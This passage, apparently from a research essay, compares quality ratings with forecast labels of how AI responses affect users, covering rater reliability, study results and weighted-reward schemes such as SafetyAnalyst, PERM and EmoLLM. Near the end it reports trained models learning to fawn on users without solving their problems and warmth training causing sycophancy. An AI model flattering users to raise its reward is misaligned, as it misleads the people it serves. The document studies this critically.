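The chatbot left people 9 points less lonely than they had predicted, but the order of the four activities was the same in the forecasts and the results. People were less accurate about the size of the differences. They expected a conversation with a person to leave them 7 points less lonely than one with the chatbot, but the actual difference was under 2 points and could be due to chance. De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half the people they recruited, mostly for failing a question about the instructions, though they report similar results without that exclusion.

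A level error that affects only one option can reverse the order. *The efficiency-gain illusion*, by Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), gives an example from three studies with 2,691 participants. The tasks were simple, such as adding two numbers or writing a thank-you note. People expected an AI chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5. They predicted the time without help fairly accurately, at 99 seconds against an actual 94, but they thought using AI would take half as long as it did. On the easiest tasks, they expected AI to be faster, but it was 10 seconds slower.

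People also underestimated how much they would use AI. One group said they would use it for 33% of the tasks, while another group, given the choice, used it for 47%. Participants who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely to recognise that the easy tasks were faster without it. A rater who uses AI every day may therefore be no better at predicting how much time a response will save the user.

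The same mistake occurs in skilled work. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI tools slowed experienced software developers by 19%, although the developers had expected to work faster. METR has since said that newer tools probably do save developers time, but its later data are hard to interpret because many developers did not want to do some tasks without AI. The developers' forecast may be right for today's tools, but they had no good grounds for it at the time.

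### What makes forecasts more accurate

Professional experience doesn't reliably indicate who will predict well. The academics and practitioners in the mask study predicted better than the public, but the political professionals did not. A few personal traits may matter. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who described themselves as more empathetic predicted other people's choices about risk more accurately. *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions* reports that lonely people predict emotions less reliably. Neither finding is a good reason to screen raters by personality. A developer can instead test applicants on past conversations with known outcomes and keep those who rank the responses correctly.

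Telling raters to imagine themselves in the user's place probably won't help. In 2018, Eyal, Steffel and Epley reported 25 experiments on whether taking another person's perspective improves predictions of what that person thinks or feels. They found no consistent benefit, though most people expected one. Asking the other person did improve accuracy. A rater can't usually talk to the user, but the assistant can ask a question before it gives advice, and the rater can read the answer. In the sister example, the assistant might ask how earlier quarrels had ended, which one rater needed to know.

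Models may respond differently to such instructions. When Hong and colleagues told five models to work out the user's knowledge, goal and emotional state before judging a response, the models' accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points. General instructions to reason step by step did not consistently improve accuracy.

Feedback on past forecasts seems more useful than experience alone. The trained model in UXBench learned from about 17,000 responses with known user reactions and scored 77.2%. An untrained preview model from the same family, Hunyuan 3, scored 64.3%. The human experts received no practice cases, so Hong and colleagues don't show how much people would improve with them. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that brief training in probability and working in teams both made forecasts more accurate in tournaments about world events. Those forecasters could look for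 news about each question, while a rater has only one conversation to read.

Paying raters for accuracy can help when they have the information they need but don't take enough care. In a 2001 experiment, Klein and Hodges found that people inferred someone's thoughts and feelings from a video more accurately when they earned money for correct answers. To pay raters this way, a developer needs to know the outcomes of at least some conversations, and should choose a payment rule that rewards honest probabilities. Payment doesn't give raters facts they lack, such as how the sister behaved in the past.

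Averaging several raters' forecasts removes some of the errors that differ from one rater to another. It does nothing about the errors they share. If each rater's forecasts have a correlation of *r* with what happens, and a correlation of ρ with every other rater's forecasts, the average of *k* raters has a correlation of

$$r_k=\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

If the typical correlation between one rater and the cooking assistant's users is 0.24, averaging three raters who have a correlation of 0.70 with one another would raise it to only 0.27. Averaging an unlimited number would raise it to only 0.29. If the raters were equally accurate but had a correlation of only 0.20 with one another, averaging three would raise it to 0.35, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to 0.54.

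Adding raters helps most when they make different mistakes. For family quarrels, a developer could recruit people of different ages and backgrounds, including some who have received such a call. It could also average people's forecasts with a model's, since the experts in UXBench seemed too harsh where the models were too generous. But raters who all read the same one-sided account of the quarrel will tend to misjudge the sister in the same way.

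## Testing whether forecasts carry more signal than quality scores

Inaccurate forecasts are still worth collecting if they rank responses better than the quality scores that the same money would buy. A label's *signal* is how well it ranks responses by their later effect on users at a given cost. If quality scores rank response A above response B, forecasts rank B above A, and users do better after B, then the forecasts had more signal for that pair. The developer needs to know which kind of label is right more often over many pairs.

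### Longer forms and closer agreement

The seven answers on the form for the sister example add little to a quality label, which can be a single number, if they all follow from one overall impression. Psychologists call this a halo effect. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They took the perspective of the person asking and scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on 18 scales. Most of the scales rose and fell together. The tightest group contained satisfaction, trust, intention to use the recommender and intention to buy, so the workers hardly separated how pleased the person was from what the person would do next, which raters must be able to do for forecast labels to be useful.

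More detail about the responses may not help much either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates people's ratings of AI responses to features of the text, such as relevance, coherence and length. The model that wrote a response and the response's position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding all the text features raised this to 25.6%. Weights fitted to people's first ratings correctly predicted which response they preferred in 54.8% of 17,908 later pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

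Close agreement between raters shows reliability, which is how consistently they label the same response. Their labels can still have low validity, which is how closely a label tracks the later effect, because raters may share a mistake. The cooking assistant's raters, for example, agreed well with one another but poorly with the users.

Language models can have the same problem. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people labelled the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Outside raters and five models, including GPT-4o, then labelled the same posts. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human raters did. But both groups' agreement with the people who wrote the posts ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

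The models still did better than people. On average, they identified 50% of the emotions authors had chosen, compared with 29% for raters who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and 24% for other raters. But when a model or a person named an emotion, it matched the author's choice less than 40% of the time. Relief, the emotion response A seems most likely to produce, was among the hardest for everyone to identify. Newer models may do better, but these raters had an easier task than forecasters do, because they read the author's own words about something that had already happened.

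### How noise hides a label's validity

Reliability still matters because noise weakens a label's observed relation to the outcome. The attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, shows by how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{label}}\times R_{\text{outcome}}}$$

Each *R* is a reliability, the share of a measure's variation that is not noise. The true correlation is the one the developer would find if it could average away all the noise. Errors that raters share lower the true correlation but leave the label's reliability high.

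Outcomes are very noisy. Suppose equal numbers of users read responses A and B, and 30% call after A and 42% after B. Even a label that always ranks B first would have a correlation of only 0.125 with whether each user calls, because most of the variation between users is unrelated to the response. This noise lowers the correlation with outcomes equally for quality and forecast labels, but comparing them requires many users.

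The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters from the reliability of one:

$$R_k=\frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.30, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.68 under the Spearman-Brown formula. Substituting that formula into the attenuation formula gives the earlier equation for averaging forecasts.

A developer can now work out how much more valid a less reliable label has to be. If forecasts are noisier than quality scores, they break even when their true correlation with the outcome is higher by a factor of

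$$\sqrt{\frac{R_{\text{quality}}}{R_{\text{forecast}}}}$$

### The film conversations as a worked example

Müller and colleagues report reliabilities for questions about satisfaction, which is close to a quality label, and intention to purchase, which is close to a forecast. The last row of the table adds a case where an intention label takes twice as long as a satisfaction label, so the same budget yields half as many intention labels.

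| Raters per conversation | Reliability for satisfaction | Reliability for intention to purchase | Factor needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each label | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.17 |
| About five for each label | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Six for satisfaction, three for intention | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.25 |

If satisfaction had a true correlation of 0.40 with the later effect, intention would need a correlation of 0.47 to match it with one rater, or 0.43 with five. If each intention label cost twice as much, the required correlation would be 0.50. Pooling raters makes the noisier intention label more competitive, but only if the developer can afford as many intention labels as satisfaction labels.

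The break-even factor depends on what "reliability" means here. Müller and colleagues divided the variation in scores into three parts: real differences between dialogues, differences in how strict raters are, and everything else. Their single-rater figure is

$$R_1=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dialogue}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{dialogue}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

where each σ² is a variance. A strict rater therefore counts as noise. That is appropriate when different people rate different responses, but too pessimistic when the same person rates both, because the strictness cancels out.

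The team also calculated an intraclass correlation, a common measure of reliability that has no separate term for raters. It was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 scales, including satisfaction and intention to purchase. These zeros look more like a problem with fitting the statistical model than the effect of strict and lenient raters, which is how Müller and colleagues explain them. In their own formulas, the intraclass correlation includes differences in strictness in "everything else", so both measures divide the dialogue variance by roughly the same total. Strictness should therefore lower both measures, yet one is zero where the other is 0.30.

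A third measure, Krippendorff's alpha, gave 0.28 for satisfaction and 0.21 for intention to purchase. These are close to 0.30 and 0.22, which makes those two figures more believable. But the figures come from conversations between people about films, and nobody recorded whether anyone bought or watched one. The workers also rated unrelated conversations, which usually differ more than two answers to the same message about a sister, so reliability could be lower for ranking such answers.

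### Judging on another person's behalf

Evidence on AI systems also suggests that raters agree less when they judge for someone else. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), two people judged each of 175 pairs of conversations about booking hotels and restaurants, and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying. They agreed on 65.1% of the pairs that neither called a tie (kappa 0.304), and on 47.4% of pairs when ties counted as a third answer (kappa 0.189). Language models had played the users, so no real user's opinion could show which rater was right.

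For comparison, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students compare the quality of 720 pairs of AI responses, with two students judging each pair. The two students gave the same answer, which could be "neither", on 59% of pairs. Ties made up about a fifth of the answers in both studies. The studies used different materials and raters, so the 12-point gap in agreement is only a rough sign that quality is easier to agree on.

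Dsouza and Kovatchev's results also show that agreement is a poor guide to which question to use. The same students scored each response separately, and these scores were about as reliable as the comparisons, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.43. But when the team converted the scores into comparisons, they had a correlation of only 0.55 with the students' direct comparisons. The mismatch could come partly from ordinary inconsistency and partly from a real difference in what the two questions measure. Neither kappa shows which ranking would be closer to a later effect.

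Two models judged the hotel and restaurant conversations. Where there was a clear winner, they agreed with individual people 76.3% of the time, more often than people agreed with one another. This can again make the models look better than they are, because a judge who answers more consistently will tend to get such a result even without knowing anything more about the user.

When raters judge how readers will react, a high rate of agreement can be mostly due to chance. For *GoodNewsEveryone* (Bostan, Kim and Klinger, 2019), three people judged each of 9,932 news headlines. Pairs of raters agreed 71% of the time on whether a headline was emotional and 69% on whether it would stir up an emotion in readers. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.34 for the first question and 0.09 for the second. These values imply chance agreement of about 56% and 66%. If most raters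 usually answer "yes", they will often agree even if they noticed nothing in common.

However, according to Bostan and colleagues, Buechel and Hahn found in 2017 that annotators agreed more when they judged a text from the reader's perspective. Because that perspective can be more or less reliable, a developer has to measure the reliability of its own question.

The kind of reaction also matters. In *Substance over Style* (2025), users, experts and a language model rated conversations with AI coaching agents. Experts and users agreed with each other more than either did with the model, but agreement was only low to moderate. It was by far the lowest on questions about motivational interviewing, a counselling method that tries to strengthen people's own reasons to change. Whether response B strengthens the user's own wish to call is a similar question.

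### Quality and effect ratings of health messages

Health researchers have come closest to comparing the two kinds of label directly, because they often use both to choose messages for a campaign. Baig, Noar and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, analysed a trial in which 703 American smokers had messages about either toxic chemicals or litter on their cigarette packs for three weeks. At the end, they rated six statements about the quality of the messages, such as "This message is convincing", and three about effects, such as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke".

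The team then estimated how each rating related to behaviour while holding the other constant. Higher ratings for effect were associated with more attempts to quit (a standardised coefficient of 0.66), more cigarettes forgone (0.53) and more put out early (0.36). Higher ratings for quality were associated with paying more attention to the messages (0.82), but not with any of the three behaviours. The effect scale was more closely related to what smokers did, even though it had half as many statements and was slightly less reliable (0.90 compared with 0.94).

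The smokers reported their behaviour in the same survey as their ratings, so those who had tried to quit may have concluded that the messages had discouraged them from smoking. The two ratings were also correlated at 0.82, which makes their separate contributions hard to estimate. Higher ratings of quality were even associated with fewer attempts to quit, which Baig and colleagues suggest may be a statistical accident. Gottfredson, Noar and colleagues also favour effect ratings in *Message perceptions and effects perceptions as proxies for behavioral impact* (2021), but they analysed the same 703 smokers.

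A later trial collected ratings before the final outcome. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either anti-vaping advertisements or unrelated videos over three weeks. The advertisements made them less open to vaping. Effect ratings accounted for far more of this change than quality ratings did, with an estimated indirect effect of −0.30 for effect ratings and −0.04 for quality ratings.

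These results are the best direct evidence for asking about effects, but both trials asked people about effects on themselves. An adolescent knows whether an advertisement has discouraged them from vaping, while an outside rater has to guess what a stranger will do.

The correlations also compare people, whereas a developer wants to compare messages. Suppose that users from close families call 60% of the time after message A and 72% after message B, and users from distant families call 10% and 22% of the time. A rater forecasts 70% after A and 60% after B for close families, and 20% and 10% for distant ones. These forecasts would correlate with who calls, because they are higher for users from close families, who do call more often. But they rank A above B for both groups, although B leads to more calls in both.

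### Polls that ask who will win

Elections provide the strongest case for asking people what will happen instead of what they prefer. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compared asking people how they intend to vote, as most pollsters do, with asking them who will win. It used American surveys that asked the same people both questions, usually about a month before a presidential election. In 345 state contests, the majority's expectation was right 279 times (81%) and the majority's voting intention 239 times (69%). When the two differed, in 76 contests, the expectation was right about three-quarters of the time.

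Rothschild and Wolfers attribute the advantage of expectation polls to what voters know about other people. In their model, voters answer as if they had polled 20 of their friends. In a state that splits 55 to 45, one voter's intention matches the winner 55% of the time. A voter who hears from 20 people chosen at random and goes with the majority is right about 67% of the time. This extra information helps most in small samples, and the state samples averaged 38 people. It also helps expectation polls do well with unrepresentative samples, because a Republican may know how Democratic friends plan to vote.

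A quality score resembles a voter's intention, and a forecast resembles a voter's expectation of who will win. But the voters had information about the election because they and their friends were part of the electorate, while raters have no such connection to the user or the sister. Rothschild and Wolfers also found that expectations work particularly well when people have varied social networks and don't rely too much on the same information. Raters who all read the same conversation rely heavily on the same information.

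The comparison with elections works better if the question is about many users. A rater can't know whether this user will call their sister, but may have seen several friends or relatives fall out. A developer could ask, "Out of 100 people who sent a message like this and read this response, how many would contact their sister within a week?" Different raters would contribute different experience. Their answers would be most useful for comparing kinds of response, such as those that suggest a call and those that don't.

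In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy described another method, called "surprisingly popular", which is meant to find knowledge that only a minority has. People answer a question and also predict how others will answer it, and the method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to say yes. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, so the method selects it.

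For the sister example, suppose 35% of raters say B will lead to more calls than A, but raters on average predicted that only 20% would say so. The method would select B. That makes sense if the minority includes people who know something that others miss, such as family counsellors. If no rater has special knowledge, an unexpectedly popular answer may only mean that raters misjudged how others would answer.

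### A direct comparison on AI responses

No published study appears to have tested both quality labels and forecast labels of the same AI responses against what users later did. Several studies include part of this design. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), for example, people rated AI responses from their own conversations and could rate them again later. Some changed their ratings after running the code or trying the advice, and trust ratings changed most clearly. The table shows what each of the closest studies lacks.

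| | Compares quality with effect questions | Uses AI responses | Follows real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Yes | No | Outcomes and ratings in one survey |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, for three weeks |
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues | No, asks about satisfaction only | Yes | No, models play the users |
| *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* | No, users rate their own conversations | Yes | Yes |

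A developer could fill this gap by extending the earlier follow-up trial on family quarrels. The assistant would write two responses to each user and show one at random. Raters would then label both responses without knowing which one the user read. One group would score quality, and another would forecast whether the user will contact the relative within seven days, so that raters' opinions of quality don't influence their own forecasts.

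Both groups should spend the same total time rating each response. If a forecast takes twice as long as a quality score, each response could get six scores from one group or three forecasts from the other. A week later, the developer asks users the same questions as in the earlier trial and whether, looking back, they think the response was good for them.

When the same response is rated higher by both quality scores and forecasts, the outcome can't show which label carries more signal, so the comparison depends on the pairs where their rankings differ. Because the assistant chose at random which response to show, about half of the users in these pairs will have read the response with the higher quality score, and the rest will have read the one with the better forecast. If the second group does better, the forecasts had more signal.

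The number of users needed depends on how often the forecasts are right in these disagreements. Suppose the better response in each pair gives a 42% chance of contact and the other gives 30%. If forecasts pick the better response 70% of the time, the expected difference between the two halves is 12 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 4.8 percentage points. The table shows how many replies are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

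| How often forecasts are right when the labels disagree | Expected difference in contact | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0 points | about 500 |
| 80% | 7.2 points | about 1,400 |
| 70% | 4.8 points | about 3,100 |
| 60% | 2.4 points | about 12,600 |

These replies must all come from users whose pair divided the labels. If that happens in 30% of pairs and 70% of users reply, 3,100 replies require about 15,000 conversations. The reply rate could easily be lower. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, only 71 of 182 conversations (39%) had both an initial and a later rating, and at that rate the developer would need more than 26,000 conversations. Raters can finish labelling within the week, so the developer can save some money by contacting only the users whose pair divided the labels. Even so, this is a much larger project than the trial with a few hundred users. That trial can show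 that quality scores are higher for the wrong version, but not that forecasts would do better across many pairs.

The experiment could also test users' own forecasts, since people in the health trials seemed to know how messages affected them. But asking users whether they will call may prompt them to call. The developer should ask a random half of users and check whether that half makes more calls.

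### What the Brier score can and can't decide

The same data can show whether the forecasters' percentages are accurate. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the user makes contact and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of a 45% chance that the user will call scores 0.30 if the user calls and 0.20 if the user doesn't. Raters get the best expected score by giving their honest probability, so the Brier score can also be used to set their pay.

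Comparing Brier scores is a poor way to decide between the two labels. In the earlier example, the rater who ranked the responses correctly has a worse expected score (0.267) than the rater who ranked them wrongly (0.233). Forecasting 36% every time would score 0.230, and forecasting the true rates of 30% and 42% would score 0.227. Knowing the 12-point effect exactly therefore improves the score by less than 0.004.

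The developer must also turn quality scores into probabilities before it can calculate their Brier score. It can use half of the followed-up users to estimate how often people make contact after responses with each quality score, then test those estimates on the other half. For a fair comparison, it should also use the first half to correct the forecasts.

### What would favour each label

Before looking at the outcomes, the developer should choose one main measure and the smallest difference that would justify changing labels. Forecasts are the better label if users who read the response with the better forecast do better on that measure by at least that amount, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. Quality scores are better if users who read the response with the higher quality score do better. If the interval is narrow and close to zero, the developer might as well keep the simpler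 label. If the two labels rarely favor different responses, the forecasters are probably reporting a general impression of quality, as the film raters seem to have done.

Using contact as the main measure would give forecasts an advantage, because the forecasters were asked to predict contact. Baig and colleagues cite a principle from psychology that a rating predicts behaviour best when it is as specific as the behaviour itself. Raters who scored quality may have been judging something else, such as whether the user should stay away from the relative. A fairer main measure would be one that neither group had to predict, such as users' judgement a week later of whether the response was good for them. Forecasts could predict contact better than quality scores do, but predict that later judgement less well. They would then be useful for predicting calls, but training on them could still make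 the assistant worse for its users.

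## Turning forecasts into a reward

Accurate forecasts aren't enough to train an assistant, because training needs a single number for each response. To get that number, someone has to decide which effects are good and how much each one counts.

### From probabilities to one number

The simplest method is a weighted sum. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x,y)\,v_k$$

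where *p_k* is the forecast probability of effect *k*. The value *v_k* records whether the effect is good or bad for the user, here simply +1 or −1, and the weight *w_k* sets how much it counts compared with the other effects. The table applies the formula to the sister example with invented numbers.

| Effect | Weight × value | Probability after A | Probability after B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
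| Feels better tonight | 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Calls within a week | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Relationship worse in a month | −3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −1.20 | −0.75 |
| **Reward** | | | | **0.05** | **0.80** |

B scores 0.75 higher than A, although A does more for the user's mood. A would score higher only if the weight on feeling better tonight rose above 3.5. A developer who sets that weight at 1 and a user who would set it at 3 would therefore both choose B, even though their values differ.

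Forecasting errors are a bigger threat to B's lead. If the other forecasts are right, B loses its lead only if its predicted chance of a call is too high by at least 0.375, which would put the true chance below A's. For the relationship forecast, an error of 0.25 is enough because it has a larger weight, and the effect is harder to predict because it is a month away. Overestimating both of these forecasts for B by 0.15 would also erase the lead.

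A sum can count the same benefit twice. If a call is good only because it tends to repair the relationship, the last effect in the table already counts that benefit. Without the separate credit for calling, A scores −0.35 and B scores −0.20, and A scores higher than B only once the weight on mood exceeds 1.5.

Values also depend on the user. If the sister is abusive, a call is probably harmful and its value becomes −1. A then scores −0.75 and B −1.20, so A ranks higher even though the forecasts are the same.

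The overall size of the weights also matters, because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If that model gives A and B equally often and the penalty's strength τ is 1, a reward gap of 0.75 in B's favor produces about two Bs for every A. Doubling all the weights raises this to about 4.5 Bs for every A.

A developer can train one model to predict each probability separately and apply the weights afterwards. Changing the weights then requires no new labels, and anyone can see which effect determined a ranking. A reward model that learns only the totals of 0.05 and 0.80 has neither advantage.

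### Weighted forecasts already in use

Social media companies have ranked posts by predicted user actions for years. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics cites a reading of the code that Twitter published in 2023. According to that reading, the formula multiplied the predicted probability of each user action by a weight. A like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet, so a post with a 1% chance of a reply outscored one with a 20% chance of a retweet.

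According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Twitter also gave a high weight to the chance of negative feedback and did not appear to count how long people paused on a post. The institute approved of both choices, because people pause on trashy posts that they would never share. The code that X (formerly Twitter) released in 2026 does predict pausing, along with 14 other actions. It also subtracts points for likely blocks, mutes and reports, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. All these forecasts cover only what people do on the platform, not whether they are glad of it the next day.

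An early system that forecasts effects on people's lives is SafetyAnalyst, which Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAFETYANALYST*. It decides whether a request is safe to answer by imagining that an AI complies, then working through five steps:

1. It lists everyone the answer could affect, typically 10 to 15 parties.
2. For each party, it lists actions that could harm or benefit them, such as fraud.
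3. For each action, it lists the effects, choosing from 15 kinds of harm and 15 matching benefits.
4. It labels each effect as low (under 30%), medium or high (over 70%) in likelihood, gives it one of four levels of severity, and marks it as immediate or later.
5. It multiplies the weights for the action, likelihood, severity and timing, then adds up the results, with benefits counting as negative. A total above zero means the request is unsafe.

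Five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated examples of this analysis for about 19,000 requests. The team trained two small models on these examples, one for harms and one for benefits. It then fitted the 28 weights to 500 requests that already had safety labels.

A request to explain how phishing scams work scored −0.05, just on the safe side. Its largest harms included two financial losses that added 0.07 each. If a bank doubled the weight on those losses, the total would rise to 0.09 and the request would be rated unsafe. The main advantage of this design is that the bank can see what it is changing and doesn't have to retrain the models.

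SafetyAnalyst averaged an F1 score of 81.2 out of 100 across six test sets. F1 is high only when a system catches most harmful requests and raises few false alarms. GPT-4 averaged 81.6, and WildGuard, the best of the specialised filters, averaged 71.7. But WildGuard did better than SafetyAnalyst on four of the six sets. SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard comes mostly from the largest set, which supplied over half of the requests. If every set counts equally, the two are about level. SafetyAnalyst was also much slower, taking 6.1 seconds per request compared with 0.2 for WildGuard.

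When Li and colleagues randomly shuffled the likelihood labels, F1 on one test fell from 88.8 to 76.6, while shuffling the severity labels made almost no difference. But good classification does not prove that the forecasts were right. People who gave an opinion judged the small models' harmful effects plausible only 54% of the time, and nobody checked any of the effects against real events.

The fitted weights would also be a poor choice for personal advice. Low-likelihood effects counted for almost nothing, so a one-in-five chance of death would barely affect the score, and a benefit counted about 8% as much as a comparable harm. Effects that the models fail to predict don't count at all. For example, SafetyAnalyst did not identify the physical danger to babies when asked about a post urging parents to feed them honey, which can cause serious illness. Li and colleagues warn that adding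 up harms and benefits is not enough for safe decisions.

### Rewarding a predicted change of mood

SafetyAnalyst filters requests rather than training an assistant. Several systems from 2026 train an assistant on predicted effects, nearly always effects on the user's emotions.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond with more empathy. For each of 3,000 messages, the model analysed the user's state and then replied. GPT-4o-mini scored how well the analysis understood the user and how well the reply expressed that understanding. It also took the user's side and scored how supported the user would feel, which is a forecast label that the team calls reception. The reward combines the three scores with a harmonic mean:

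$$r_{\text{empathy}}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{understanding}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{expression}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{reception}}}}$$

One low score pulls the combined score down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary average. A further "bystander" score then takes points off replies that are inaccurate, repetitive or flattering.

The trained model scored 66.6 out of 100 on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence graded by a language model, up from 60.1. Training with a leading general-purpose reward model instead gave 62.3. Little of the gain came from the forecast, since removing the reception score lowered the result only to 65.6, while removing the score for understanding lowered it to 62.3.

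Wang and colleagues also asked 68 people to compare replies. On EQ-Bench3 scenarios, 72% preferred the PERM model overall to the one trained on the general-purpose reward. On simpler conversations, participants split evenly on which model showed more empathy. The problems were invented, so these results are outsiders' judgments of quality.

*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives predicted reactions a larger role. After each reply in training, the model plays the user and predicts how the user's needs, view of the situation and emotions will change, up to three steps ahead. A judge rewards the prediction for being plausible and fitting the reply's strategy, rather than for showing a good effect. A separate reward for the whole conversation measures how much the user's predicted mood improves, and another covers factual reliability.

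In the table, "success" means that a model judged that the simulated user's emotional problem was satisfactorily resolved within the allowed number of turns. The middle accuracy column shows the model after a first stage of training, before it received any of these rewards.

| Conversations | Success, original model (%) | Success, EmoLLM (%) | Accuracy, original model (%) | Accuracy, before rewards (%) | Accuracy, EmoLLM (%) |
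|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 88.7 | 92.1 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| Technical help | 77.6 | 83.2 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 95.4 |
| Medical questions | 89.2 | 95.3 | 87.5 | 76.1 | 91.9 |
| Academic peer review | 83.4 | 96.2 | 83.8 | 78.9 | 86.7 |

When Zhang and colleagues left out the rewards for predicted reactions, success in emotional support fell to 87.2%, slightly below the original model. The forecasts seem to have mattered more here than in PERM. But a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, both played the user and judged the replies during training, and language models also produced the test results. The only human evidence is the team's own blind ranking of 100 scenarios, which favoured EmoLLM and which the team treats as supplementary.

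These mood rewards cover how the user is likely to feel by the end of a conversation. That is the first effect in the table for the sister example, and A wins 0.85 to 0.55 if it is the only effect counted.

Other teams have refined the reward while still measuring effects only within the conversation. *MICA* (2026) rewards the change in a simulated user's state after each reply rather than the state itself, because a poor reply can score well if the user was already calm. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against fixed priorities, since someone may want reassurance first and practical guidance later.

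*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward weights with the user's emotional state. Its simulated user can gain emotional relief or a clearer way of thinking about the problem. Clear thinking gets the most weight when the user is moderately worked up, and relief gets more weight when the user is very upset or emotionally flat. The system averaged 79.1 out of 100 in the same simulator that had supplied its training rewards, compared with 66.9 for an earlier method that rewards emotion alone.

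If one gain is positive and the other negative, Bo and colleagues switch to equal weights to keep improvement in one from making up for harm in the other. Equal weights don't prevent this, since a gain of 0.6 in mood and a loss of 0.2 in clear thinking still give a reward of +0.2.

### Who sets the weights

Developers set weights even when they don't mean to, because leaving an effect out gives it a weight of zero. They also have a commercial interest in the weights, since an assistant that settles a family quarrel in one conversation may earn them less than one that users consult about it every night. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational AI should owe its users a fiduciary duty, like the duty a trustee owes to a beneficiary. Under that duty, a company could still pursue engagement, but only where it did not conflict with the user's best interests.

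Weights learned from people's judgements depend on what those people judged, even though this method looks more neutral. Fitting the weights to ordinary quality labels may defeat the purpose of the forecasts. Raters scored A above B, so matching their choice with the other two weights fixed would mean raising the weight on tonight's mood above 3.5. The people who supply the weights should therefore judge descriptions of the effects, such as whether a better evening is worth a worse month, without seeing the responses.

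Users have the strongest claim to decide how to weigh their comfort against their later goals. But many won't want to fill in a form, and someone who has just quarrelled with their sister may choose different weights than they would the next morning. A developer could ask about general goals when the user sets up the assistant, then let the user change them at any time.

Users have a weaker claim to decide how much harm to other people counts. A user who is furious with their sister might give her feelings a weight of zero. Public rules, or panels that include people in the sister's position, are a better way to set these weights. Li and colleagues suggest fitting SafetyAnalyst's weights to labels from a particular community, but they have not tested this across different populations. A majority's weights could also suit some families badly, such as those where relatives normally keep their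 distance after a quarrel.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing, and by what procedure. Whoever decides, the developer can publish the weights and report how often a different set would change the chosen response. If most rankings stay the same across the weights people propose, disagreement about the weights matters less.

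### Flattery and paternalism

An assistant rewarded for making users feel better will probably learn to agree with them. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with a weak bystander penalty or none, it began to fawn on users without solving their problems. The overall EQ-Bench3 score barely reflected this, falling only from 66.6 to 66.2 when the penalty's weight was reduced from 0.5 to 0.1.

Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained this way became less reliable and more sycophantic, even though its instructions for rewriting responses in a warmer tone included preserving every factual detail.

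Adding later effects to the reward reduces the incentive to flatter, but it is open to the objection that it is paternalistic. The user asked whether they were right, and B suggests a phone call. If the relationship had a large enough weight, the assistant would press for a call regardless of what the user wanted. Changing the weight on mood can't answer both objections, because raising it encourages flattery and lowering it encourages paternalism.

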